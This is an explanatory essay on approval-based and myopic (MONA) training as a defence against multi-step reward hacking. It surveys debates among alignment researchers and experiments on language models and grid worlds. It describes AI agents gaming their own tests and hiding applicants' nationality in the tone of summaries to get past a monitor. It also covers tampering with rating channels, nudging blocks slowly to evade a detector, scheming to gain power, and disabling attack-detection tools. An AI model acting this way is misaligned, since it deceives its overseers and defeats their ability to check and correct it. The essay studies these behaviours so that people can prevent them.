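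Making forecasts too vague to reproduce the propaganda would also make them too vague for the overseer to reward other plans that depend on fine detail. If an agent is building a rocket, the overseer has to foresee which nuts and bolts it will need months later, or they can't approve of making them. A forecast could in principle be detailed enough for rockets but too vague to carry the propaganda's influence. Ngo thought this unlikely because small errors usually do more damage in engineering than in persuasion. Even a loose paraphrase of a persuasive message can often still persuade.

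Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, challenged the assumption that the overseer must evaluate the agent's plans. If the agent learns to imitate what a capable overseer would do, its training score depends on how closely it matches the overseer, not on what its actions are expected to achieve. Ngo called this reasonable but doubted that imitation would compete with other training methods.

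In the interview with Filan, Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy like the novelist's could be optimal even under myopic training, but he thought training was unlikely to produce it. Training changes a model gradually, toward nearby behavior that gets better ratings, whereas Ngo's story begins with a model that already plans far ahead and has the goal of manipulating people.

Filan answered with a story in which the agent starts out with no such plan. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce a mild neurotoxin that makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, predicts that they will feel woozy and give a thumbs up, and therefore gives a thumbs up now. A slightly stronger batch then gets a slightly better rating, and so on. Lindner saw no reason why this wouldn't work as described. He thought the overseer's prediction had made the present approval depend on the future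 reward.

He did have a partial remedy. A person who watches a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it will probably be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it. The same reply weakens Ngo's third step, since people can foresee that propaganda would persuade them without the forecast itself persuading them. The reply works only if they judge the predicted future by their present standards, rather than treating their future approval as evidence that things went well.

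Filan then sorted overseers by how much they foresee:

- Overseers who don't foresee the high reward see no reason to approve the early move.
- Overseers who foresee the high reward and understand the bad method behind it reject the move.
- Overseers who foresee the high reward but miss what is wrong with the method approve the move. Filan called this the "middle zone of knowledge".

Lindner expected the middle zone to be rare, because it requires someone who predicts the future very well but overlooks how it comes about. Filan suggested a case that seems more ordinary, in which the AI sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, and gives it a target. The overseer can be confident that the optimizer will hit the target without knowing how. Lindner agreed that approving the optimizer for this reason gives the outcome reward early. He said that designers have to avoid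 such approval signals, but that his team had no general way to do so.

The middle zone may be more common than Lindner suggested. Managers often hire contractors because of their past results, without understanding their methods. An overseer who trusts an AI because of its track record is doing something similar, and relying on the track record becomes more tempting as the AI gets better at things people can't follow. Ngo's dilemma is therefore most serious for overseers who are better at predicting results than at understanding how the agent gets them.

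### Berries and power

Ngo also denied that approval avoids the incentive to seek power, which Shah had traced to simple rewards. Suppose an overseer's approval of an action depends on how many berries they expect it to produce. If the overseer knows that controlling more land leads to more berries, they will strongly approve of acquiring land. Approval that ignores such connections would be safer, but it couldn't train a very good berry picker. Ngo concluded that it doesn't help if most approval functions are safe, because the useful ones are not.

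Shah replied that the overseer would reject a takeover, and Ngo answered that the same person could also respond with a negative reward. Ngo granted that approval might force people to watch more carefully, but he doubted that anyone would use it just for that, because predicting the consequences of every action takes so much work.

Turner asked why manipulating an overseer would lead to power-seeking, since an agent could mislead someone without gaining any power. Ngo answered that overseers of a competitive agent must rate actions by how much they help to reach valuable states, and power helps to reach most of them. Overseers could give unauthorized power grabs low ratings, but they could also give them low rewards if they noticed them.

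Ngo's comparison works for behavior that overseers notice, but less well for tricks they miss, such as the sensor's double count. Someone would have had to discover the double count to penalize it with a reward, whereas the overseer gave covering the sensor a low rating without knowing about the double count. Approval offers weaker protection against power-seeking, because people can easily see why money, land or influence would be useful. The overseer then has to recognize that the agent shouldn't have them, even if they would help it get more berries.

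Shah eventually decided that the main disagreement was whether people can approve of actions without estimating how good the consequences will be. Ngo thought they would have to estimate consequences when an agent invents new strategies. Nobody has reliable habits for judging an unfamiliar strategy, so the overseer will imagine the outcomes, score them and turn the scores into ratings. In effect, the overseer mentally calculates a reward function and converts it to a value function.

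As an example of judging by habit or intuition, Shah said that most people reject killing one person to save five with the victim's organs, and he doubted that they decide this by comparing outcomes. He conceded that overseers would probably have to focus on consequences if the agent were smarter than they were. But he expected overseers to remain smarter than the agent with AI help, which would let them judge in other ways too. Ngo had also been assuming a smarter overseer, and thought the answer would depend on how the amplification worked.

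### Long-term goals without long-term rewards

Shah and Ngo agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition, because an agent may plan far ahead just to earn its next rating. An agent can predict distant consequences without caring about them, but according to several later arguments, approval training could produce agents that care about the distant future for its own sake.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI might pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. Such an AI needs a goal that extends beyond the training episode, which is the period in which the consequences of its actions can affect its training signal. Training never directly rewards an AI for caring about anything after the episode, and it penalizes an AI that openly gives up reward within the episode for a more distant goal.

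Suppose a company wants an AI that maximizes profit over the next year. A year is too long to wait for each training signal, so the company rewards short pieces of work according to how much they seem likely to raise profits. Carlsmith points out that the AI might learn to care about those assessments or about the long-term profits. If a supervisor judges well and is hard to manipulate, an employee who pursues profit can do as well in performance reviews as one who focuses on pleasing the supervisor. An AI that pursues long-term profit could likewise earn as much reward as one that pursues good assessments, so training could produce an AI with a goal that extends beyond the episode.

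Better oversight doesn't remove this possibility. The more closely the ratings track long-term results, the better an AI that wants those results will score. Worse oversight makes different goals harder to tell apart. In Carlsmith's example, a supervisor expects the AI's work to make the company successful in three years but can't tell whether it will also cause serious harm to others. If training waited for the results, the supervisor could tell. Carlsmith therefore thinks that judging long-term effects in advance could make it easier to accidentally instill a dangerous goal.

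Byrnes describes a similar mechanism in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. The AI thinks in isolation, proposes a step, and sometimes has that step audited before anything happens. The audit affects only the thinking that led to the step. Byrnes agrees that this should stop training from reinforcing power-seeking that nobody noticed. But the AI will form expectations about the future, because they help it predict the auditor's judgments, which are partly accurate. Good ratings will then tend to go along with future results that the AI expects, and the AI may come to want those results.

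Byrnes accepts that training would remove such long-term desires whenever they led to a bad rating, but he thinks they would usually help the AI in the next audit, so training would strengthen them. They might conflict with good ratings only in a very unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI could act on them before any correction arrived. He expects this in AI that learns somewhat as the human brain does, with a critic and a model of the world, and he warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

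In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes makes a stronger claim about rewards that depend only on an AI's visible behavior or its effects. Under such rewards, an AI can't distinguish being punished for lying from being punished for getting caught, and he expects it to learn to avoid getting caught. He is less certain about MONA, which he rejects mainly because he thinks it would make AI much less capable. He treats accidental long-term desires as only a possible problem with it, and he even thinks the similarly short horizon of much current language-model training helps limit long-term power-seeking.

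In the discussion under that essay, Shah argued that if training rewards actions only for what happens within some time T, an AI should want to seek power only when doing so is useful within T. Byrnes replied that people can want things much further in the future than anything they have experienced, citing his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. The example shows that an agent's plans can extend beyond its training history. But human learning credits actions for later rewards, so the example is weaker evidence about an agent that has only ever learned from feedback on single steps.

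*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reaches a related conclusion from the assumption that training strengthens whatever motivations lead to rewarded behavior. Under ordinary RL, an AI that wants good outcomes does well because those outcomes produce rewards. Rewarding approval instead weakens this link, so it can weaken selection for such motives. But a schemer is an AI that wants influence after training so that it can pursue some other goal. It tries to earn high scores whether they come from outcomes or approval, so replacing one with the other doesn't change how strongly training selects for it.

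This doesn't mean that schemers are likely. The same essay notes that speed may count against them, because an AI saves effort if it pursues reward without first reasoning about why reward serves a distant goal. Schemers may also mistake training for real use, and training could then remove them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. It also stresses that AIs with different motives can behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. Good ratings in training therefore can't show whether approval has produced an agent with long-term goals.

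Carlsmith also gives a reason to think an AI could do useful long-term work without such goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI proposes the next steps and optimizes only for the immediate reward for each proposal. If the person can recognize good steps but not invent them, the AI's best strategy may be to propose steps that really lead to the money. It would then be planning for next year only because doing so earns an immediate reward.

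This would give the overseer much of the benefit of long-term planning without an agent that has long-term goals. Carlsmith doesn't assume this will be easy. Designers may not be able to control which goals an AI learns, other people could turn a short-sighted but powerful AI into a dangerous long-term planner, and some tasks may be too hard for anyone to check. In the example, the AI must also be too weak to seize control of its own reward.

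## Does it matter whether approval depends on outcomes?

Ngo argued that useful approval has to rest on forecasts of what an action will lead to. Farquhar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they distinguish forecasting an outcome from checking it. They allow an overseer to spend months researching how promising an action looks, but not to adjust the rating after seeing the outcome. The experiments suggest that, even if approval is a value function, as Ngo held, this restriction matters when the record of outcomes is wrong or the agent can influence it. When the record is accurate and the agent can't influence it, approval based on outcomes can work well.

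### Two tasks for a language model

Farquhar and colleagues built two tasks for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each task has two steps, with a reward after each step. They trained agents with ordinary RL and with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary RL also credited the first step with the second step's reward, while MONA credited each step only with its own. The first step's reward served as the approval score, because work on that step is useful only for what follows.

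The first task is a programming exercise. The designers have no reliable way to check the result, so the agent first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. A fixed copy of the model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but it is not told to consider whether they cover the whole problem. The agent then writes the program and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Tests that are correct but trivial therefore make this reward easy to earn.

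Across ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more recorded reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, and MONA's did better. One problem asked for a program that sorts a list. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Both agents had tried the trick during training, so MONA didn't avoid it just because it had never come across it.

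In the second task, the agent decides on invented loan applications. The applicant's cash flow predicts the recorded decision 70% of the time and nationality always does, but the designers don't want the agent to use nationality. The agent first summarizes the application, and a monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. The agent then decides from the summary alone, earning 1 if its decision matches the record and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that uses only cash flow can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

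In five runs, the agents trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The researchers then swapped only the nationality in each application. The scores dropped sharply, which showed that the decisions depended on nationality. The agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of their summaries. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the swap made no difference to their scores.

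In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The results barely changed, and the ordinary RL agent still conveyed nationality only indirectly. The first-step reward therefore had little influence in the loan task. The comparison is good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the hack, but weak evidence that approval can supply foresight, because the MONA agent hardly needed any. In the interview with Filan, Lindner suggests the agent did well because the applications were short and the summaries had room for every relevant fact.

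### A rater that liked thorough tests

Filan objected that trivial tests in the programming task are still correct, so they should earn full reward in the first step even under MONA, and nothing would steer the agent away from them. Lindner replied that nothing would steer it toward them either, so it would probably keep the habits it started with. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner said that the rater probably favored thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

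Both methods used the same rater, so the rater's taste can't explain why their results differed. But it may explain why MONA's tests were good. Under MONA, a slight preference for thoroughness is enough because no other reward competes with it at that step. Under ordinary RL, it competed with the reward for the program, which had ten times the weight of the reward for the tests. Lindner thinks such a rater is a fair stand-in for a person, who would also find ten copies of one test odd. That argument is reasonable for clumsy tricks, but it doesn't cover a trick that looks better to the rater than honest work.

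MONA also doesn't help with hacks that fit into one step. On the second step of the programming task, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They expect single-step hacks to be easy to fix, and this one was, but they had to notice it first.

A third language-model environment produced no clear result because ordinary RL led to no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Instead, the agents tried several ways of coordinating without settling on one and ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA.

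The researchers had also designed the successful tasks to make hacking easy to see. Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but that training language models over many steps was too difficult when the project began. The programming task is also artificial because the researchers told the model, which was already good at such problems, to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

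### Longer horizons and noisier approval

The researchers studied longer tasks in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can block a camera and then push two boxes into a hole instead of one. They varied the optimization horizon M, the number of steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. Approval stands in for the rewards from later steps. M = 1 is MONA, and M = 50 covers the whole episode, as in ordinary RL.

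With accurate approval, the agent began to block the camera once the horizon was long enough to include both the preparation and the extra reward. When the researchers changed the world so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. The safe limit therefore depends on the length of the hack. Designers of a real system wouldn't know that length, so they would have to guess a low limit.

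The researchers also added random noise to the approval scores. An agent that looked only one step ahead then often failed at the task, but with a longer horizon, real rewards compensated for the errors in approval. Lindner recalls that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave good behavior, and he was surprised at how little harm the noise did. The agent needed a longer horizon to be competent, while hacking still began at about the same horizon, so the safe range lost some of its shortest horizons.

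Lindner acknowledges, though, that random noise is a mild test, because independent errors will rarely favor every move that a hack requires, whereas a systematic bias could. He expects that few such biases would reward the preparation for a hack, but he calls this an open question. Even random noise did harm in one experiment, where agents that received no approval needed longer horizons to solve the task but avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval.

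A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance either. In the decision problem with returns of 91 and −91, the agent chooses only once, between two paths. As Lindner remembers it, the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 along one path and −1, 10 and −100 along the other.

| Steps counted | First path | Second path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 + 10 = 9 | Second |
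| 3 | 1 − 10 + 100 = 91 | −1 + 10 − 100 = −91 | First |

Designers therefore can't assume that each extra step gives up a little safety for a little more performance. Also, only a one-step horizon excludes later rewards completely. With a longer horizon, rewards outside it still influence the agent's later moves, and those moves affect the rewards inside it.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers trained neural networks in the same grid world and found the same contrast between MONA and ordinary RL. Heath (2026) confirmed this from the released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The researchers also started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the habit away. Because MONA also affects which strategies an agent tries, an agent might avoid the hack only because it never discovers it. This agent already used the hack, so the changed incentive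 must have made it stop.

### Approval from a frozen model

The most direct test of outcome-dependent approval used the loan task again. Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by giving it to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, which then made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic because the agent writing the summary got no credit for its own later decisions.

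The hack returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model responded to the tone, although nobody had trained it to, and swapping the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. The agent had no reason to cooperate with its future self, but it could still earn approval by influencing the frozen model. In the terms of the theorem about control incentives, the approval now causally depended on a later event.

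To check how much ordinary RL had relied on the same weakness, the researchers gave the ordinary RL agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training the two did about equally well, so the agent was mostly exploiting reactions the model already had. Later the agent did much better, because it had learned to write and read the signal together. A hack can therefore start by exploiting a judge's existing habits and later depend on coordination across steps.

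Approval in Camera Dropbox also depended on outcomes, but this did no harm. The approval score was the value of each position to a policy that pushes in one box and stops. Such a policy would never exploit a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval. The frozen loan model, in contrast, completed the hack without any sign that something was wrong. Calculating outcomes seems dangerous mainly when the calculation assumes the task will be finished by a person or model that would also finish the hack.

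### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. Their own mistakes can still get through, but the agent earns nothing for setting up a plan that only the agent could complete.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. This allows plans that the overseer can judge but couldn't carry out. It also brings back Ngo's worry about the novel, because the overseer now has to imagine what the agent will do next.
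3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Traders might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing about it.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or for real, and bases the rating on the result. This brings back any hack that the overseer might complete by accident, and the agent gains by nudging them toward it. The frozen loan model failed in this way.
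5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. Nearly all the incentives of ordinary RL return, except those to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer does the same calculation as ordinary RL. The whole problem returns.

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they say they used it in their main experiments. Their ranking rests mostly on argument, since they have tested only parts of it.

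The third method shows that a ban on checking outcomes isn't enough. The traders in the prediction market haven't seen the result, but an accurate forecast of a faulty reward is as harmful as the reward itself. The forecast puts the overseer in what Filan called the middle zone of knowledge. Lindner thought a market might be safe if every trader reasoned like the overseer, but could fail if some traders spotted the hack.

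Overseers can safely see some results. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Shah recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent what happens immediately after each click. This would prevent many silly mistakes. It also adds little risk if the steps are small, because a MONA agent already has an incentive to influence the state right after its action.

What an overseer may learn from earlier runs is harder to define. As the sensor robot example showed, an overseer who rates moves by the rewards that followed them in earlier runs is only supplying a critic's return estimates, even if each rating comes before the outcome. The blog post rules out step rewards that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes", which includes these ratings.

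But an overseer with no experience of outcomes couldn't forecast anything. It seems to matter whether the overseer learns how things work or only what scores well. Suppose the overseer of the sensor robot studies past runs. If they discover that a covered sensor counts one part twice, they will rate covering it even lower, but if they notice only that covering the sensor comes before high scores, they may rate it higher.

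### Tampering with the rating itself

An overseer's sound judgment can be corrupted before it reaches the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with the channel that carries their feedback. Ngo co-authored the paper in the same year that he published his case against myopic training.

In decoupled approval, the agent's policy independently picks two actions in each situation. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the query. Training then adjusts only the probability of the query.

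Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 0.8 and a tampering action deserves 0.1, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent rated on the actions it takes receives 0.8 for honesty and 10.1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the agent is rated on a queried action, which is chosen independently of the action it takes. If it takes each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating for either query. The honest query then averages 5.8 and the tampering query 5.1, so training favors honesty.

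The proof follows the same logic. If the true approval of query k in state s is δ(s,k), and tampering adds c, the average training update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇log π(k|s)]

Here π(k|s) is the probability that the policy picks k, and ∇log π(k|s) gives the direction in which to change the policy to make k more likely. The term with c vanishes because c is independent of k and ∇log π(k|s) averages to zero. This requires tampering to shift the ratings of all queries equally. If tampering could raise only its own rating, the two sides would no longer be equal.

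Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores each rating, and an agent can change the rating by moving them. Ordinary RL agents tampered in 78% of episodes. With policy-gradient training, myopic approval reduced this to 18%, and decoupling reduced it to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback didn't pass through the blocks. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

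As the theory predicts, the myopic agents without decoupling moved a block if they came across one on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for blocks. The researchers also gave ordinary RL agents a penalty from a trained tampering detector. Those agents ended up tampering in 84% of episodes and learned to move each block a little at a time, which often kept the detector from reacting.

The approval in this experiment came from a Q-function that the researchers had trained on true rewards, so it was a learned critic's estimate based entirely on outcomes. It still gave good guidance because the agent couldn't corrupt those rewards and they matched what the researchers wanted. Dependence on outcomes therefore isn't harmful in itself. Decoupling protects a good rating from tampering but doesn't correct a misleading one.

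### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend nearly the opposite of MONA. They want evaluators to see what follows from an AI's advice before rating it. They worry that an AI can influence the evaluator's forecast. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has the screen a customer wants, the customer expects to be happy and gives a high rating. Training on that rating teaches the assistant to raise expectations, whether or not the product is good.

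Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant gives its advice, a model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs. The evaluator sees this result before rating the conversation. The simulation may contain errors, but the researchers argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort it as long as the predicted outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product.

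In the main test, the assistant could see the true features of three products, but the customer couldn't. The true value of the outcome was −1 if the customer bought a product that failed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on price, if they bought a suitable product. A language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the true value to below zero. Training on hindsight ratings improved both.

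The researchers then tried the trained assistants on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is a serious problem for approval based on foresight, because a MONA agent has the same incentive to make its present action look good. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the shopping assistant's deception is a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to prevent. They warn that hindsight feedback can bring back multi-step hacks, citing the frozen loan model as an example. They would keep foresight and use other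 methods to help overseers recognize misleading claims.

The two experiments are consistent because their outcomes differ in how well they measure success. In the shop, the simulated result shows whether the customer got what they needed, and it depends on facts the assistant can't change, such as a television's screen. In the loan task, the recorded result rewards using nationality, which the designers don't want. Hindsight corrects bad forecasts when the outcome measures success well, but it passes on any flaws in that measure. Hindsight is also riskier in long tasks, because the agent has more chances to change how the outcome looks.

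An evaluator could also have caught the false claim about the television without hindsight, by checking it against an accurate list of features before anyone bought anything. The rating would then not have depended on the agent's later results. For harder tasks, the overseer may have no comparable reference to check.

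## Can the overseer foresee enough to train a capable agent?

An overseer who judges a research plan or a business strategy without a reference to check it against has to rely on foresight, which may not be good enough. Overseers won't reward a good action if they can't see why it's good, and the agent becomes less capable. They may also reward a bad action whose flaws they miss, which makes the agent less safe. Caution doesn't solve this, because overseers who reject everything unfamiliar also reject good actions. Giving unfamiliar actions the benefit of the doubt lets bad ones through.

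### Moves that nobody would have approved

Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that producing such a move with MONA would be difficult or impossible, because no human overseer could have predicted its value. AlphaGo's designers only had to write a program that checks who won. Ngo argued that if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move, they would have taken years or decades longer.

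Go is a favorable case for ordinary RL, though, because winning is exactly what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery, or the agent could have reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer measures what people care about. Overseers can't always tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask. Whether avoiding the mistakes is worth giving up the discoveries depends on how much people stand to gain from good novel strategies or lose from bad ones, and on how likely the agent is to learn each kind.

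Approval can also be a handicap in everyday work. In one of Ngo's examples, an agent sends an email. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the reply. A reward for a good reply then reinforces the email as well. Under approval, the overseer must judge the email immediately. A speech is easier to judge by the audience's reaction than from the draft, and a startup idea is easier to judge once someone has tried it. An overseer who can't wait has to predict every mechanism the agent should learn to use. Ngo concluded that the overseer must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

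He also named cases where the handicap is smaller. Very long plans need forecasts under any method, and an agent that only proposes ideas, such as scientific theories, suffers less from the lack of later feedback. Approval also becomes more competitive if RL turns out to be bad at tracing rewards back to the actions that produced them, because the overseer does that work instead.

Ngo considered a compromise called semi-myopia, in which the overseer watches a whole run and then rates each action separately. The overseer could, for example, read the reply to an email before rating the email. But the ratings would again depend on later events, and Ngo accepted that this makes manipulation easier. He was more hopeful about adding some myopic supervision to training that mostly uses ordinary RL.

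### Actions that work for unknown reasons

Christiano described a harder case, in which an action reliably leads to good results but finding out why is very difficult. He thought that much of people's intelligent behavior may depend on regularities like this. An overseer who insists on understanding the reason cannot approve the action. AI assistants might eventually help the overseer find the reason, but by then the agent may be capable enough to find other actions that work for even more obscure reasons.

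In an interview, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, he said, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

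An overseer could also approve a design because the AI's earlier designs worked. Christiano considered this reasoning too important to leave out, but warned that it brings back one of the dangers of training on outcomes, even if the overseer never sees the outcome of the current action. The agent may know about a flaw that its past successes don't reveal.

### How an agent can outdo its overseer

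Despite these examples, an agent trained on approval can sometimes do better than its overseer. People can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves, and an agent may carry it out faster and on a larger scale than they could. Shah added that an agent can find strategies that its overseer would have thought of eventually but hadn't yet.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about how well a MONA agent can perform. Both assume that the approval of an action equals the return that some policy π would go on to collect from the next state:

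rᴬ(s,a) = E[V_π(s′)]

- **Theorem C.3:** If π is an optimal policy, the MONA agent's policy is optimal too.
- **Theorem C.4:** If π is an expert's policy, the MONA agent's expected return from any state is at least as high as the expert's.

Theorem C.3 holds because an agent with exact values for optimal play needs to look only one step ahead. Theorem C.4 is more surprising, since the expert may be far from optimal. Suppose an expert can start a task with action x or y, neither of which earns an immediate reward. The expert would later earn 5 after x and 7 after y, but habitually picks x. An agent imitating the expert also picks x and earns 5. A MONA agent receives approval of 5 for x and 7 for y, so it picks y.

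The agent may then improve on the expert again. Suppose that after y, another habit would lead the expert to earn 7, but a better second move would earn 9. The better move gets higher approval, so the agent takes it and earns 9, while the expert would have earned 5 on the same task.

The proof replaces the expert's choices with the agent's, one at a time. The first replacement can't lower the expected return, because the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert handled everything afterwards. The same is true of each later replacement, until the agent makes every choice. Unlike imitation, MONA improves on the expert by one step of lookahead in every situation.

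One step of lookahead still wouldn't find Move 37. Suppose there is a third opening action, z, which leads to a position that the expert would handle badly:

| First action | Return if the expert finishes the task | Return with the best possible play |
|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 5 |
| y | 7 | 9 |
| z | 3 | 20 |

The expert's approval of z is only 3, so the agent never tries to exploit that position. Ordinary RL could find the 20, but it would do so whether the 20 came from brilliant play or from a sensor that counts each part several times.

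### What the theorems assume

Theorem C.3 requires an overseer who knows the value of optimal play, which is what an overseer of a highly capable agent is least likely to know. The theorem also measures success by the recorded reward, so ideal approval includes any fault in that reward.

Theorem C.4 requires less, but the expert must still know how well they would do after every available action, including actions they never take. An expert who always picks the same action may know little about the others. Suppose the expert expects to earn 8 after action w, which they never take, but would really earn 1. The agent picks w and can do worse than the expert.

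Small errors may not matter in a single choice. The values of x and y differ by 2, so y is still rated above x as long as each rating is off by less than 1. But small errors can add up over a long task. If every rating is within 0.1 of the correct value, the agent's choice can be worse than the expert's by at most 0.2, but over fifty choices the loss can reach 10. The theorems are good evidence that approval doesn't cap an agent at its overseer's performance, but not that human approval is accurate enough for the agent to exceed it.

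Even accurate approval of this kind can reward the wrong behavior, as it did when the frozen loan model supplied it.

### How far people can see ahead

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best measurements of human foresight. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals averaged 0.26 points more per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had been about 20 points ahead.

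| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

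Other comparisons had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a separate benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026.

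Most overseers will also be worse forecasters than the people in these comparisons. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times.

The AI systems' advantage comes partly from how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. The essay also says that these systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

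Ngo's condition that the overseer be more intelligent than the agent therefore looks hard for an unaided person to meet, at least for this kind of forecasting. The comparison with approval is inexact, though, because tournament questions concern public events, such as whether an American state will restrict data centers. An overseer has to predict what would follow from one action rather than another, in a project they may know well. They also have to judge whether the result would be good, which tournaments don't test. Asking an AI forecaster for help predicting would carry the same risk as using a prediction market.

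### Bad actions that look good

Better forecasts don't help if the agent knows something about its action that the overseer can't find out. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. To solve it, the overseer must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Even a very intelligent overseer may be unable to do this, because it could lack a relevant fact that the agent has.

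His early example was an AI that people train to create original art. If the overseer can't distinguish original work from plagiarism, the agent can copy and still get a high rating. In a later example with higher stakes, an agent defends a computer network, and the overseer can see every bit it sends but can't tell what the bits will do. If the overseer rewards the agent whenever the network seems safe, the agent may learn to disable the tools that would reveal an attack.

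The agent can learn more than the overseer even if both have access to the same data. Training adjusts the agent on a huge number of examples, from which it learns complicated patterns. The overseer can study those examples too, but may not find the same patterns.

In an online discussion with Christiano, a reader suggested several simple remedies:

- **Give a low rating to any action the overseer doesn't understand.** Christiano replied that actions don't divide neatly into those people understand and those they don't. Every action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that they don't. The transparent dust guard has an obvious purpose, so it would pass this test.
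- **Ask the agent to explain its action.** An explanation tells the overseer why the action is good, but they may need a hint about why it is bad. The agent may also have learned a pattern that such hints can't convey.
- **Ask how much the overseer would approve if they had thought of the action themselves.** Christiano answered that people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works, unless they got lucky or ran a powerful search. An agent's proposal may well come from such a search.

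The same idea can be safer coming from a person, for the reason given in the last reply. Someone who thinks of fitting a dust guard probably just wants to keep out dust, whereas an agent that has compared ten thousand moves may have picked it because of the effect that the overseer missed.

The reader also expected further training to remove an agent with a hidden aim, since an agent that cared only about approval would get slightly better ratings. Another participant agreed in theory but noted that RL doesn't reliably find the best agent. Training would also need the two agents' ratings to differ in order to remove the one with the hidden aim. If the harmful plan looks best to the overseer, more training makes that plan more likely.

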